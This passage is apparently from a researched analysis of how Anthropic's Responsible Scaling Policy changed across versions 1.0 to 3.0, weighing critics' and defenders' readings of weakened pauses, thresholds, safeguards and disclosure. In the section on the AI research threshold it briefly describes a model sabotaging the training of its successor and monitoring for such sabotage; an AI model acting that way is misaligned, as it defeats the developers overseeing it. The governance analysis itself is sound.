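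SaferAI objected mainly that the new version was less precise. Its researcher Henry Papadatos pointed out that Anthropic had replaced a test score with a description, which he argued a company could keep reinterpreting as its models improved. He had expected the policy to become more specific with experience.

That argument assumes the old threshold was precise, but Stein-Perlman learned in the comments that it was less precise than he had thought. He had accused Anthropic of misreporting its own policy, because he read RSP 1.0 as setting the ASL-3 threshold at 50% on the five tasks, while Anthropic's evaluation report for Claude 3 Opus treated the same score as only a "yellow line". Evan Hubinger, who works on Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team and had helped with the update, replied that the difference was in terminology. Anthropic used "yellow line" for the score above which it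 could no longer rule out the dangerous capability.

Another commenter then checked RSP 1.0 and largely agreed with Hubinger. Its appendix describes the five tasks as "examples and as placeholders" that would almost certainly change, so the threshold applied to tasks of that kind in general. Stein-Perlman withdrew the accusation and wrote that he had corrected it everywhere he had made it publicly.

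But the same commenter thought the five tasks made a poor early warning. A model able to pass 60% of such tasks would pass two or fewer of any five about a third of the time, if its results on them were independent, and so miss the 50% mark despite having crossed the real threshold. Counting one success in ten tries as a pass reduces this danger but doesn't remove it.

The old threshold was a number attached to tasks that Anthropic could replace. It was still easier for an outsider to check than "fully automate the work" of a junior researcher, and both critics were right that the new text is vaguer. Stein-Perlman also claims that the new threshold is higher, which doesn't depend on how precise either version was.

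### The weapons threshold

The change to the weapons threshold was smaller. RSP 1.0 covered any model that would "substantially increase the risk of deliberately-caused catastrophic harm" compared with search engines and textbooks. RSP 2.0 covers any model that could "significantly assist" people with basic scientific training in obtaining, producing or deploying chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic compares what these people could do with the model to what they could do with the online resources of 2023, given funding and up to a year.

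Stein-Perlman did not think this was really weaker, except that it might leave out help to moderately sophisticated groups. His judgment covers only these weapons, not cyberattacks, which the old definition of catastrophic misuse could also cover. RSP 2.0 sets no threshold for cyberattacks. Anthropic listed them among the capabilities that "require significant investigation" and promised to test for them before or after deployment.

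### When and how to evaluate

RSP 1.0 required an evaluation after every fourfold increase in effective compute and "every 3 months" to catch improvements from fine-tuning and better tools. RSP 2.0 keeps the fourfold trigger but replaces the three-month interval with "six months' worth" of such improvements. Anthropic said it made the change because the old schedule had pushed its teams to prioritize the frequency of evaluations over their quality.

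Stein-Perlman called this weaker but thought six months acceptable until models came closer to being dangerous. The word "routinely" bothered him more. Anthropic promises to run preliminary assessments routinely and to start a comprehensive one if six months have passed. If it checked after five and a half months and again two months later, the comprehensive assessment would start late without breaking the policy.

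The complaint puzzled Hubinger, who read the policy as already promising an assessment every six months. Stein-Perlman agreed that Anthropic surely intended six months, but he asked Hubinger to say so explicitly, because his own work is largely comparing companies' commitments and he wanted a sentence he could cite. A third commenter pointed out that the old rule set a deadline for finishing evaluations, which is awkward when nobody knows how long they will take, while the new rule sets a deadline for starting them. Under RSP 2.0, Anthropic should "ideally" finish within about a month.

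In RSP 2.0, Anthropic also dropped its fixed safety buffer. Under RSP 1.0, it designed evaluations to trigger when a model was still a factor of six in effective compute below the level of concern. A model that narrowly avoided the trigger could then grow fourfold before its next evaluation and still be below that level. Anthropic wrote that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to determine what the buffer should be. That is a fair reason to distrust the factor of six, but it would also have been a reason to choose a larger one.

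Anthropic must now make an affirmative case that a model is far enough below each threshold, instead of relying on fixed tests. If it can't, it must act as though the model has crossed that threshold. This is stricter on paper, because uncertainty now counts against the model.

Readers on LessWrong argued about whether the new policy would be stricter in practice. One objected that the decision now rested on the judgement of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jared Kaplan, its new Responsible Scaling Officer, and that Amodei had a strong incentive to deploy. Another replied that the two men could only approve or reject a report that already argued the model was below the threshold, and that the old policy hadn't set its evaluations in advance either.

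The first reader retracted both points, perhaps too readily in the second case. Anthropic's changelog describes the old method as "prespecified evaluations" and mentions the inconvenience of having its board approve them beforehand. The reader stood by a broader complaint, which the two texts support, that the response policy used to start from a test result and now starts from a conclusion Anthropic reaches internally.

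### Safeguards for ASL-3 models

Before deploying an ASL-3 model under RSP 1.0, Anthropic had to have "world-class experts" attack it and "fail to elicit" information that would significantly help someone cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expected this testing to take at least "many dozens of hours" for each topic. It also had to keep inputs and outputs for at least 30 days.

The test in RSP 2.0 is whether the safeguards make Anthropic "robust to persistent attempts to misuse the capability in question". Expert testing is still one of the seven criteria, but Anthropic says in a footnote that it is not specifying the number of hours or what counts as a pass. The 30-day log retention period has become "any necessary retention of logs". Anthropic announced the change and called the new requirements "less prescriptive and more outcome-focused".

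Stein-Perlman thought this reasonable up to a point, because it is hard to know in advance which safeguards will work. But he judged the new standard weaker and not very meaningful, and said it would fail what he called the LeCun test, after Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who is sceptical of catastrophic risk from AI. A policy passes the test if it would still be adequate when adopted by other companies, including those whose leaders don't share Anthropic's concerns.

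The ASL-3 security requirements changed in much the same way. RSP 1.0 listed measures such as sweeping the premises for intrusions, limiting the number of queries per set of credentials and setting traps for attackers. RSP 2.0 requires Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights" and sets out what it must do to show this. The policy says Anthropic expects the work to occupy roughly 5 to 10% of employees. Anthropic had put the share at around 8% that May, so Stein-Perlman inferred that it was not planning an increase.

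At first he found the new security standard far too vague. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that Anthropic had dropped some specifics but had become much clearer about which attackers it must stop and how it must check its defences. He thought the new version was less vague on the most important points, but agreed that it would fail the LeCun test because the guidance on auditing was too imprecise.

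This changed Stein-Perlman's mind. He wrote that a company that committed to particular measures would waste resources, since nobody knows yet which ones will matter. He thought it better for a company to commit to a goal and a way of showing it has been met. He added that strong commitments of this kind need outside auditors.

One change complicates Greenblatt's point about clarity. In RSP 1.0, Anthropic promised that states would not be able to steal the weights "without significant expense". In RSP 2.0, it places state programmes that "specifically target us" outside the scope of ASL-3. The new wording is more specific but appears to commit Anthropic to less, so Stein-Perlman's "not weaker" seems generous here. Anthropic's changelog describes the change only as having "clarified" who is in scope.

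Much of the disagreement over these safeguards is about who decides whether Anthropic has met the standard. An outsider can check whether a company keeps logs for 30 days, but whether its defences are "robust" is a judgement, which RSP 2.0 leaves to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. Anthropic added a third-party review about once a year, but the reviewer checks whether the company followed its procedures, not whether the safeguards work.

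Stein-Perlman wanted strong outside audits. Zac Hatfield-Dodds of Anthropic replied that he knew of no third party able to do them, and called the idea "a fabricated option". Someone from METR responded that this would be a misleading conclusion. They wrote that METR was short of capacity, but that companies' reluctance to share access and information was the bigger obstacle, and that Anthropic could do substantially more to support outside evaluators. If that is right, Anthropic could have made its looser safeguards easier to trust and chose not to, at least in this version.

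### From an emergency exception to a marginal-risk clause

Both versions describe when Anthropic might relax its own rules in response to others' actions. This provision appears in RSP 1.0's section on updating the policy and in a footnote to the equivalent passage in RSP 2.0.

| | RSP 1.0 | RSP 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Who prompts it | For example, "a clearly bad actor (such as a rogue state)" | "another actor in the frontier AI ecosystem" |
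| What they are doing | Scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe is imminent | Passing a threshold, or being about to, without equivalent safeguards, so as to pose "a serious risk for the world" |
| Why Anthropic would relax its rules | To respond to the emergency, where AI can help with defence | Its own addition to the risk "would be small" |
| Role of government | Anthropic consults the authorities before acting | Anthropic argues to the US government for regulation |
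| What it tells the public | The case for acting, as far as possible | The overall level of risk from AI, including its own |

The exception in RSP 1.0 required something close to a war, but an ordinary competitor with poor safeguards could trigger the one in RSP 2.0. In RSP 1.0, Anthropic had also ruled out using competitors' risks to excuse its own, at least when deciding how dangerous a model is. To avoid a "race to the bottom", it refused to count other companies' models as part of the background risk, and wrote that a catastrophic risk from their models would not make a catastrophic risk from its own acceptable. RSP 2.0 still measures weapons risk against the resources of 2023, so a rival's model can't make Anthropic's look less capable of harm. But Anthropic can now use a rival's model as a reason to lower its safeguards once its own model has crossed the capability threshold.

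Stein-Perlman accepted the idea behind the footnote but criticised how Anthropic had drafted it. He wanted it to distinguish a company that stays behind the frontier, and so may add little risk, from a responsible company trying to win a race against irresponsible ones, which may have to add a lot. He thought the second company should add that risk if doing so lowers the total, so the size of its own contribution would be the wrong test. He also wanted Anthropic to promise a much blunter public warning if it ever used the clause, for example by stating how many deaths a year it expected to cause.

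The changelog has no entry for the footnote. In the closest entry, Anthropic reports "a number of changes" to its procedural commitments, which had included the old exception. Under Zhu's rules, the change would probably count as partly announced. A reader who relied on the changelog would not have learned that Anthropic could now lower its safeguards because of a competitor's conduct. OpenAI and DeepMind both added marginal-risk clauses to their own frameworks in 2025.

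### The pause sentence and Zhu's count

Zhu individually discusses only one commitment from this revision, the pause. In RSP 1.0, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to scale outstripped its ability to comply with the safety procedures. Zhu matches this with a sentence in RSP 2.0 about models that need ASL-3 safeguards before Anthropic has them ready. In that case, Anthropic "will act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels".

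The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can approve interim measures that are quicker to set up, provided they give "the same level of assurance" as the full standard. For example, Anthropic could block some of the model's answers or move its weights to an isolated network. If no such measure is good enough, Anthropic must withdraw the model from use or, where the problem is security, delete the weights. RSP 1.0 had only required senior staff to consider deletion.

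Zhu codes the change as a weakening, and as silent because he found no mention of it in Anthropic's account. In the announcement, Anthropic gave the opposite impression by writing that its core commitment stood. Anthropic could reply that nothing of substance had changed, because a model under equally good interim measures is no more dangerous, but its own executives judge whether the measures are equally good. One LessWrong commenter noticed that Anthropic could also rely on interim measures more or less indefinitely, because the policy doesn't say what happens if the full standard turns out to be unachievable.

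RSP 2.0 still includes a promise to pause, later in the same section. Once one model requires the ASL-3 Security Standard, Anthropic "will pause training" of any model at least as capable until the standard is in place. This supports Zhu's choice of "weakened" over "removed". The remaining promise is narrower, since it applies to later models and depends only on security. Anthropic also replaced this promise in the 2026 rewrite that Williams and Freund discuss, so analysts give different dates for the loss of the pause. In RSP 1.0, Anthropic had also promised to "manage our plans and finances to support a pause". In RSP 2.0, it promises to rehearse pauses and set expectations about them with "internal stakeholders", but doesn't mention money.

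Stein-Perlman's post doesn't mention the pause sentence, though he read the two versions closely enough to catch the word "routinely". One of his commenters noticed that he had also missed a change to Anthropic's commitment to define its ASL-4 evaluations before it first trained an ASL-3 model. RSP 2.0 requires Anthropic to test such a model against the ASL-4 thresholds before deploying it, so it can write those thresholds after training. The changelog doesn't list this change either.

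Zhu traced 73 commitments from RSP 1.0 and found that 47 were weakened, 10 were strengthened and 16 had no material change. Weakenings therefore made up 82% of the material changes to existing commitments, compared with 75% across all twelve revisions in the study. Version 2.0 also added 22 commitments, some of them substantial. For example, Anthropic promised to tell the US government when a model needs more than ASL-2 protection, and not to use employment agreements to stop staff raising safety concerns. Even if every addition counted as a strengthening, weakenings would make up 59% of the 79 material changes.

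Anthropic described this revision better than most. It fully announced 35 of the changes, partly announced 32 and left out 12. The lenient silent rate of 15% is the second lowest of the eight revisions that came with an account. This is also the only revision in which strengthenings were silent more often than weakenings on the strict reading (6 of 10, compared with 21 of 47). With only ten strengthenings, the difference could easily be chance, but the changelog suggests a reason. Anthropic said plainly that it was making its evaluation methods and safeguard requirements less prescriptive, which announced many weakenings at once. It was much less specific about its governance changes, which include several of the new promises.

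## Anthropic's 2026 rewrite, version 2.2 to 3.0

Anthropic published RSP 3.0 on 24 February 2026. Zhu traced 69 commitments from version 2.2 and found that Anthropic had left only nine materially unchanged, strengthened four, and weakened, removed or relocated the other 56. Anthropic also added 26 new commitments.

Outside readers broadly agree on what Anthropic changed, but disagree about whether it broke a promise and whether its new reports and public goals make up for the limits it gave up. Williams and Freund discuss six changes, which affect the pause, the safeguard tiers, the status of the commitments, security against states, the AI research threshold and the list of risks. The table compares the thresholds in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) with those in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026).

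| What a model can do | Required in RSP 2.2 | Anthropic's own plan in RSP 3.0 | Recommended to the whole industry in RSP 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make chemical or biological weapons | ASL-3 deployment and security safeguards | Maintain or improve ASL-3 protections | A strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
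| Help expert teams make new kinds of these weapons | ASL-4 safeguards expected, details to follow | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, covering more uses; advice to policymakers | A similar argument covering well-resourced attackers, with security against states |
| Sabotage that raises the odds of a later catastrophe | No separate threshold | Describe capabilities, monitoring and risk in Risk Reports | A strong argument that the model won't carry out such sabotage |
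| Replace an entry-level Anthropic researcher | ASL-3 security and a case that risks from misaligned goals are acceptable | No threshold | No threshold |
| Compress two years of AI progress into one | At least ASL-4 security; a similar case expected | Security research, monitoring and testing projects from the Roadmap | Security against states, controls on insiders and a strong argument about the model's goals |
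| Automate sophisticated cyberattacks | Continuing assessment, no fixed safeguards | Not covered | Not covered |

### From commitments to recommendations

In version 3.0, Anthropic separates what it plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks every frontier developer should do. Anthropic justifies the split as a response to a collective action problem. If one company paused development to build safeguards while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this hasn't happened yet but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

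A footnote in the old policy already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival neglected its own. Williams and Freund conclude that all the old commitments were conditional in principle, and that the main change is the starting point. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards that it might lower if rivals fell short, but it now starts from weaker ones and will adopt stronger ones only if other companies do or if it has a clear lead.

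Mowshowitz is harsher about the same change. He reads the footnote as covering a situation in which someone else was forcing Anthropic to act, but thinks Anthropic is now willing to cross a dangerous threshold first.

The text supports him. In an appendix on competitors, Anthropic makes three promises:

- If it has a clear lead with a "highly capable" model, it will delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained or no longer believes the lead is significant.
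- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will match their overall level of risk reduction, and delay until it can.
- If one competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

None of these requires a delay when Anthropic is narrowly ahead and one serious rival is careless. Anthropic gives a very similar situation as its reason for rewriting the policy.

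Williams and Freund accept that the collective action problem is real, but argue that Anthropic should therefore campaign harder for regulation. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, thinks sufficient regulation is unlikely. Critics replied that political will depends partly on what the leading companies tell the public, and that Anthropic's leaders have done little to make a coordinated pause seem possible. One also pointed out that signatories to the European code of practice are already supposed to proceed only if they determine that systemic risks are acceptable. The company makes that determination itself, which weakens the check, but the idea behind the old RSP still survives in a legal regime.

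### The pause

In version 2.2, Anthropic described the RSP as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep risk acceptable. Anthropic removed that sentence from version 3.0. Williams and Freund read it as implying a pause and quote Karnofsky, who calls the move away from "implied unilateral commitments" to pause the biggest change in the revision.

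"Implied" is a fair description of version 2.2. Its one explicit promise to pause training applied only until Anthropic had the ASL-3 Security Standard in place, and Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. For the next tier, Anthropic wrote that it required or expected to require ASL-4 standards, which it had not yet defined. Readers who expected Anthropic to stop if it couldn't meet those standards were relying on the general commitment.

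The strongest case that Anthropic broke a promise therefore rests on how the company and its staff had described the policy. Anthropic wrote "we commit to pause" in RSP 1.0. Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic researcher who later defended version 2.0, told a sceptic of version 1.0 that its conditions for pausing were very clear. Oliver Habryka, a long-standing critic of the company, says its employees told him more than a dozen times that the RSP would bind them even if they later wanted to back out. Some said they were ready to pause if they couldn't protect their models from state-backed hackers.

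Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic and supports version 3.0, largely concedes the point. He thinks the early text and many employees, himself included, presented the commitments as much more ironclad than they turned out to be, and that this deserves criticism. He also recalls internal discussion of something like the version 3.0 approach as early as January 2025. Anthropic published version 2.2 four months later with the general commitment still in its opening lines.

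Hubinger replies that he was explaining where the lines were and never claimed that Anthropic couldn't change them. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself, but says he has seen few specifics about who promised what. Habryka's account includes specifics, but they come from private conversations that outsiders can't check.

The best argument that Anthropic merely restated an old condition starts with the fact that the policy always had an escape clause in some form. METR recommended one in its 2023 proposal for such policies, which Karnofsky helped develop. He says a voluntary pause by one company was never a core goal. He wanted the policies to push companies to prepare safeguards, to test practices that governments could later require, and to build agreement about the risks.

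Karnofsky also argues that a company could do harm by pausing when others don't, because it can lose the ability to show that a model is safe long before it can show that the model is dangerous. Anthropic calls this the "zone of ambiguity" and gives biological weapons as an example. Its models pass most of the quick tests, so it can't make a strong case that the risk is low. But those tests don't establish that the risk is high, and an extensive laboratory trial was inconclusive. By the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available. Karnofsky expects that a company pausing on this evidence would mostly appear to be raising a false alarm.

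This is a serious argument against the old design, but version 3.0 still changes the policy. METR proposed that a company using the escape clause tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its scaling was no longer safe. In the footnote to version 2.2, Anthropic promised to acknowledge the overall risk and invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government. It has kept milder versions of these duties in its Risk Reports, but it no longer has to treat going ahead without the recommended safeguards as an exception to its own policy.

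The two camps are closer on what Anthropic should have done. Mowshowitz and Habryka both think it was right to abandon commitments it wasn't going to keep, and Mowshowitz thanks it for admitting this before a model forced it to. They object to the idea that a good reason for breaking a promise cancels the harm of breaking it. Mowshowitz now wants Anthropic to write "intend" where it writes "commit". That seems too strong for a policy whose breach could still embarrass the company, but Anthropic has made his reading harder to dismiss.

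### Safeguard tiers

Version 2.2 required higher AI Safety Levels for stronger capabilities. In version 3.0, Anthropic uses these levels only for the safeguards it already has. For more capable models, it describes the argument a developer should be able to make and which attackers that argument must cover. Anthropic says that listing controls for future models had proved "overly rigid".

That complaint fits RSP 1.0 better than version 2.2, because Anthropic had dropped most of the specific controls in 2024. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic never clearly defined the ASL-4 standards, so the next tier had no rigid list of controls either.

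Karnofsky has a better explanation, which is that ASL-3 was demanding but achievable, while ASL-4 felt daunting and abstract. He credits ASL-3 with getting many teams to work on resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. With ASL-4, staff could gamble on ambitious projects that would probably fail, or improve security a little at a time and hope that the requirement wouldn't apply soon. He also thought the prospect of an impossible requirement was distorting the company's risk assessments. Williams and Freund write that Anthropic had a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause.

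If that is right, the old tiers might have failed when they mattered most. But Anthropic had also promised in version 2.2 to describe the safeguards for each threshold before training or deploying a model that reached it, and it could have kept that promise without defining ASL-4 years ahead. Version 3.0 has no such deadline. The general recommendations are in place now, and Anthropic can decide what counts as a strong argument when it needs to make one.

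### Security against states

Anthropic's clearest retreat on a future safeguard concerns government theft of model weights. Under version 2.2, a model that could dramatically accelerate AI progress required at least the ASL-4 Security Standard, which would protect against state-level attackers. In version 3.0, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry adopt security "roughly in line with RAND SL4", the fourth of five levels of model-weight security defined by the research institute RAND. For its own models at this threshold, Anthropic plans to complete "moonshot" research projects on security against the world's best-resourced attackers.

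Anthropic illustrates the difficulty with RAND's fifth level, SL5, which RAND considers "currently not possible" without help from the national security community. But SL5 is a harder standard than the one Anthropic had firmly promised, since in version 2.2 Anthropic said only that something above ASL-4 might prove necessary. RAND's assessment of SL5 doesn't show that a company can't reach SL4.

Karnofsky does address the lower standard. He sees no plausible way for Anthropic to withstand state-backed attackers by the time it might need to, unless it pauses, possibly for years, or restricts its models so tightly that the effect would be similar. He says Anthropic's leadership sees a reasonable probability of reaching the relevant capabilities within two years. He also now doubts that protecting weights deserves so much priority over ordinary security work. Mowshowitz, by contrast, expects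 Anthropic to invest too little in security if it doesn't face the threat of having to stop.

The analyses disagree mainly about how a deadline affects a company that expects to miss it. Anthropic's experience with ASL-3 favours Karnofsky's view that achievable targets work, but the effect of enforcing an ASL-4 deadline is unknown because Anthropic withdrew the requirement first.

### The AI research threshold and the list of risks

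Version 2.2 had two thresholds for automated AI research, and Anthropic kept only the higher one, which is compressing two years of progress into one. If a model had crossed the lower threshold, the ability to replace an entry-level researcher, Anthropic would have had to produce an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risks from models with misaligned goals to acceptable levels. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic no longer commits to producing this case, though its Risk Reports may include some of the same analysis.

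The new sabotage category partly fills the gap. It covers AI systems that a company relies on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets, where sabotage is plausible, such as a model that could interfere with the training of its successor. A model could reach this point without being able to replace a junior researcher, so the new threshold may apply earlier than the old one. But the new obligation is weaker than the old requirement to make an affirmative case. Anthropic promises to describe the risk in its Risk Reports and "expects" to be able to make the strong argument it recommends to the industry.

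Anthropic also split chemical and biological weapons into novel and non-novel ones, dropped radiological and nuclear weapons from its thresholds, and removed references to cyberattacks. Williams and Freund found no explanation for these omissions. They suggest that Anthropic may now think these risks unlikely to cause a catastrophe, which is plausible, but Anthropic should have explained any such change in its view.

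### Changes Anthropic did not announce

By Zhu's count, Anthropic fully announced 28 of the 86 material changes, partly announced 31 and did not announce 27. Zhu's figures imply that it was clearer about what it had added, fully announcing 14 of the 26 new commitments but only 13 of the 56 weakenings.

Anthropic never mentioned that it had dropped its list of capabilities under watch. In version 2.2, it had promised to maintain a list of capabilities that might need more than baseline safeguards but for which it couldn't yet set a threshold. The only entry was cyber operations, and Anthropic had promised to consult experts, test its models and document any notable results. Zhu codes the removal of the commitment to maintain the list as silent. Williams and Freund also noticed that cyber operations had disappeared, but treated this as a change to the risk categories. In Zhu's reading, Anthropic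 also lost the place where it would have listed the next worrying capability.

The other unannounced change concerns security audits. In version 2.2, Anthropic promised to develop plans for auditing its security, which it expected to include independent validation of its risk assessment, sample checks on its controls, and attacks by testers who had won recognition in competitions. Version 3.0 contains none of this. The nearest text is in Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, which describes regular testing and independent review of security controls in more general terms. Zhu first coded the audits as removed and later as relocated.

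"Relocated" may be the wrong word for what happened to the audit commitment. Zhu could read only the July 2026 edition of the compliance framework, but its changelog lists no changes to the security section, so the passage was probably there from the first edition in December 2025. If so, Anthropic deleted the detailed version of the commitment in February and left a vaguer one that was already in the compliance framework. Anthropic did not connect the two in its account of the revision.

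Some of the codes are generous to Anthropic. In version 2.2, Anthropic promised to delete model weights if it couldn't secure them by other means. Zhu codes the removal of this promise as "announced", citing a sentence in which Anthropic says it is adopting "more realistic unilateral commitments". But the announcement doesn't mention deleting weights, and a reader who hadn't seen version 2.2 would have no reason to suspect the promise had existed. Zhu originally coded the change as partly announced, which seems more accurate. Zhu cites the same sentence for coding the pause as "announced", although the word "pause" doesn't appear in the announcement either.

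Version 2.2 required a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of other improvements. Zhu first coded this trigger as "removed" and "silent", then accepted the Risk Report schedule as its counterpart and recoded the change as "weakened" and "partly announced". Anthropic now reports at least every six months, but it no longer specifies an increase in capability that requires a full set of tests.

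### Whether Anthropic lowered any existing safeguard

Williams and Freund write that Anthropic "is not lowering any of its existing mitigations". This claim matters to their verdict because it means the damage is limited to promises about the future. The table compares the claim with the text of versions 2.2 and 3.0.

| Commitment in RSP 2.2 | What RSP 3.0 has instead |
|---|---|
| Safeguards that withstand persistent attempts at misuse | ASL-3 protections, with filters at least as robust as the first Constitutional Classifiers |
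| Security that protects weights against most attackers, with the groups in scope named | "A number of noteworthy security controls", at least as robust over time |
| Roughly 5 to 10% of employees expected to work on security | Nothing |
| Plans for independent security audits | Nothing; general wording in the compliance framework |
| Re-approval of ASL-3 safeguards at least once a year | Risk Reports every three to six months |
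| Withdrawal of the model, or deletion of its weights, if interim measures fail | Nothing |
| Notice to the US government when a model needs more than ASL-2 protection | Nothing |
| A baseline ASL-2 standard for every model | Nothing |

The claim mostly holds for the safeguards themselves. Anthropic trained filters called Constitutional Classifiers to block dangerous requests and answers. It names the first ones as a minimum, which gives outsiders something fairly concrete to check. It also writes that it will keep its measures "equally or more robust" even if the specifics change.

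The new ASL-3 requirement, however, covers only chemical and biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage, while the old one included help with radiological and nuclear weapons. The old policy also required ASL-3 security for a model that could replace a junior researcher. Anthropic doesn't list this requirement under the new research threshold, although a model that capable would almost certainly need ASL-3 security for biological risks.

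The claim fails for the commitments around the safeguards. Staffing, audits and notice to the government aren't mitigations that stop an attacker, but they helped show whether the mitigations were any good. The loss of the fallback is more serious, because version 2.2 stated a consequence for failing to meet the standard. Williams and Freund themselves note in a footnote that it is now unclear whether Anthropic would pause if it couldn't meet its remaining unilateral commitments.

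In February 2026, Anthropic promised less proof that its defences work and removed the penalty it had set itself if they don't. It did not promise weaker filters, and the texts can't show whether it changed anything in practice.

### Risk Reports and the Roadmap as compensation

Anthropic replaces the old limits with more disclosure. Every three to six months, it publishes a Risk Report covering all its publicly deployed models and any internal models that could pose significant additional risks, including at least those that do large-scale, fully autonomous research. Anthropic promises to describe the threats, evidence, safeguards and remaining risk, and to explain whether the benefits justify going ahead.

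The Risk Reports go further than a model card for a single release. Williams and Freund say no other frontier company gives such a structured explanation of its decisions to proceed. They especially value the coverage of internal models, since a model can be dangerous before the public has access to it. Under version 2.2, most staff received summaries of the company's safety reports with highly sensitive information removed, but they now receive the full Risk Reports.

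A report doesn't stop a release, though. Anthropic doesn't have to publish a new report with each model, but if a model is significantly more capable, it must publish a discussion of what has changed. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each report. If the decision to proceed depends heavily on the argument that rivals already create similar risks, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on its safety policy, must also approve it.

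RSP 3.0 requires outside review only if a report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic's leaders, board or Trust judge the public version significantly redacted. The policy's summary table promises external review at the research threshold without mentioning redactions, but Anthropic states in a footnote that the table adds nothing to the rest of the policy. Reviewers must have no financial ties to Anthropic and can publish their criticisms. Anthropic asks for their comments within 30 days, which may be after the board has seen the report, and doesn't promise to wait for them before deploying a model. Williams and Freund conclude that the company will for now be "grading its own homework".

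The Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy, such as keeping central records of all critical AI development and using AI to search them for signs of sabotage. Anthropic says the goals are "not hard commitments", but that it will report on its progress and try not to lower a goal merely because it can't reach it. At the research threshold, however, Anthropic writes that it "will" complete several of the same projects, and "will" is as strong as "must" on Zhu's ladder. A coder could reasonably treat these sentences as firm commitments or as a summary of the Roadmap, which disclaims hard commitments.

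Chris Painter of METR told TIME magazine that he liked the emphasis on transparent reporting and public roadmaps, but worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises gradually and no single moment sets off an alarm. A threshold that halts development creates such a moment, even if people disagree about where to put it, but a report every few months may not, however candid. Williams and Freund similarly argue that a pause could have galvanised governments, and they don't expect the same reaction to a report in which Anthropic calls the risk unacceptable and proceeds anyway.

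They nevertheless became more positive after a "rather negative" first reaction. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and the escape clause meant it had never fully promised to, so they saw the change as a smaller loss than others did. On closer reading, they also gave more weight to the Risk Reports and the Roadmap. The old policy had set broad standards for future models without explaining how Anthropic would meet them, whereas the Roadmap gives outsiders near-term goals to judge the company by.

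In their main argument, Williams and Freund compare three options. Anthropic could have kept the pause commitment and honoured it, which in its view would have meant falling behind and losing its ability to do safety research. It could have kept the commitment and used the escape clause, which would have given it a reason to understate how much risk it was adding. Or it could drop the commitment, explain why and add new measures. Williams and Freund prefer the third option because they think an honest account of the constraints is better than a commitment the company won't follow.

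The argument is persuasive as a case against keeping a promise for show, but less so as a defence of this particular replacement. Version 3.0 still lets Anthropic justify a decision by arguing that the decision adds little to the risk from rivals. Anthropic therefore still has an incentive to understate its contribution, though a board vote and a published explanation now serve as checks. Anthropic could also have dropped the pause commitment and kept more of the others. Williams and Freund suggest minimum staffing for the Roadmap's goals and board approval before Anthropic deploys models above a certain level of capability. Version 2.2 had a staffing figure for security, which Anthropic removed.

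## Anthropic's smaller revisions in 2025 and 2026

Besides its two rewrites, Anthropic has revised the RSP six times and described most of these revisions as minor or as clarifications. Zhu traced only the change from version 3.0 to 3.1. Two critics examined versions 2.1 and 2.2 in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 safeguards. Both wrote that the company had changed its promises "quietly", although Anthropic had published an explanation each time.

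### Version 2.1 and the promise to define ASL-4

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1*, published on 31 March 2025, added a threshold for models that could help state weapons programmes. A model crosses this threshold if it brings a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists close to the level of a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team.

Anthropic also split its AI research threshold in two. For a model that dramatically accelerates AI progress, it now required ASL-4 security, whereas in version 2.0 it had only expected to need protection against states. For a model that can replace a junior researcher, it promised to make a case about misaligned goals, which it had previously only expected to make. However, it required only ASL-3 security for such a model, which weakened that part of the policy.

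In the same version, Anthropic dropped its 2023 commitment to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". On the day Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the journalist Garrison Lovely noticed that the company was treating the model as ASL-3 and had "ruled out" that it needed ASL-4, but had not publicly defined ASL-4 (Lovely 2025, *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*).

A spokesperson told Lovely that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and that Anthropic had changed how ASLs work in October 2024. After the article appeared, Anthropic added that its current policy defines capability thresholds for ASL-4. Lovely replied that the original promise was more specific, because it also covered "warning sign evaluations" and applied before Anthropic trained an ASL-3 model.

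Both sides are partly right. By May 2025, Anthropic had published the thresholds that would trigger ASL-4 but not the detailed tests, and it had left the safeguards to "a future update". It could therefore conclude that Opus 4 was below the thresholds without having decided how to protect a model above them. Anthropic still promised to describe the safeguards before training or deploying a model that needed them, a full tier later than its previous deadline.

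Lovely's complaint about disclosure is weaker. He wrote that Anthropic's online version history didn't flag the removal, then updated the article to say that a redline linked from the same page did discuss it. Anthropic had also disclosed the removal in the changelog of version 2.1, seven weeks before the article. Anthropic explained that defining each tier's evaluations in advance would add complexity, because capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels".

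In its website entry for version 2.1, Anthropic calls the changes "minor updates". It mentions a new commitment to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgrades its safeguards, but not the promise this commitment replaced, so someone who read only the website would have seen an addition rather than a replacement.

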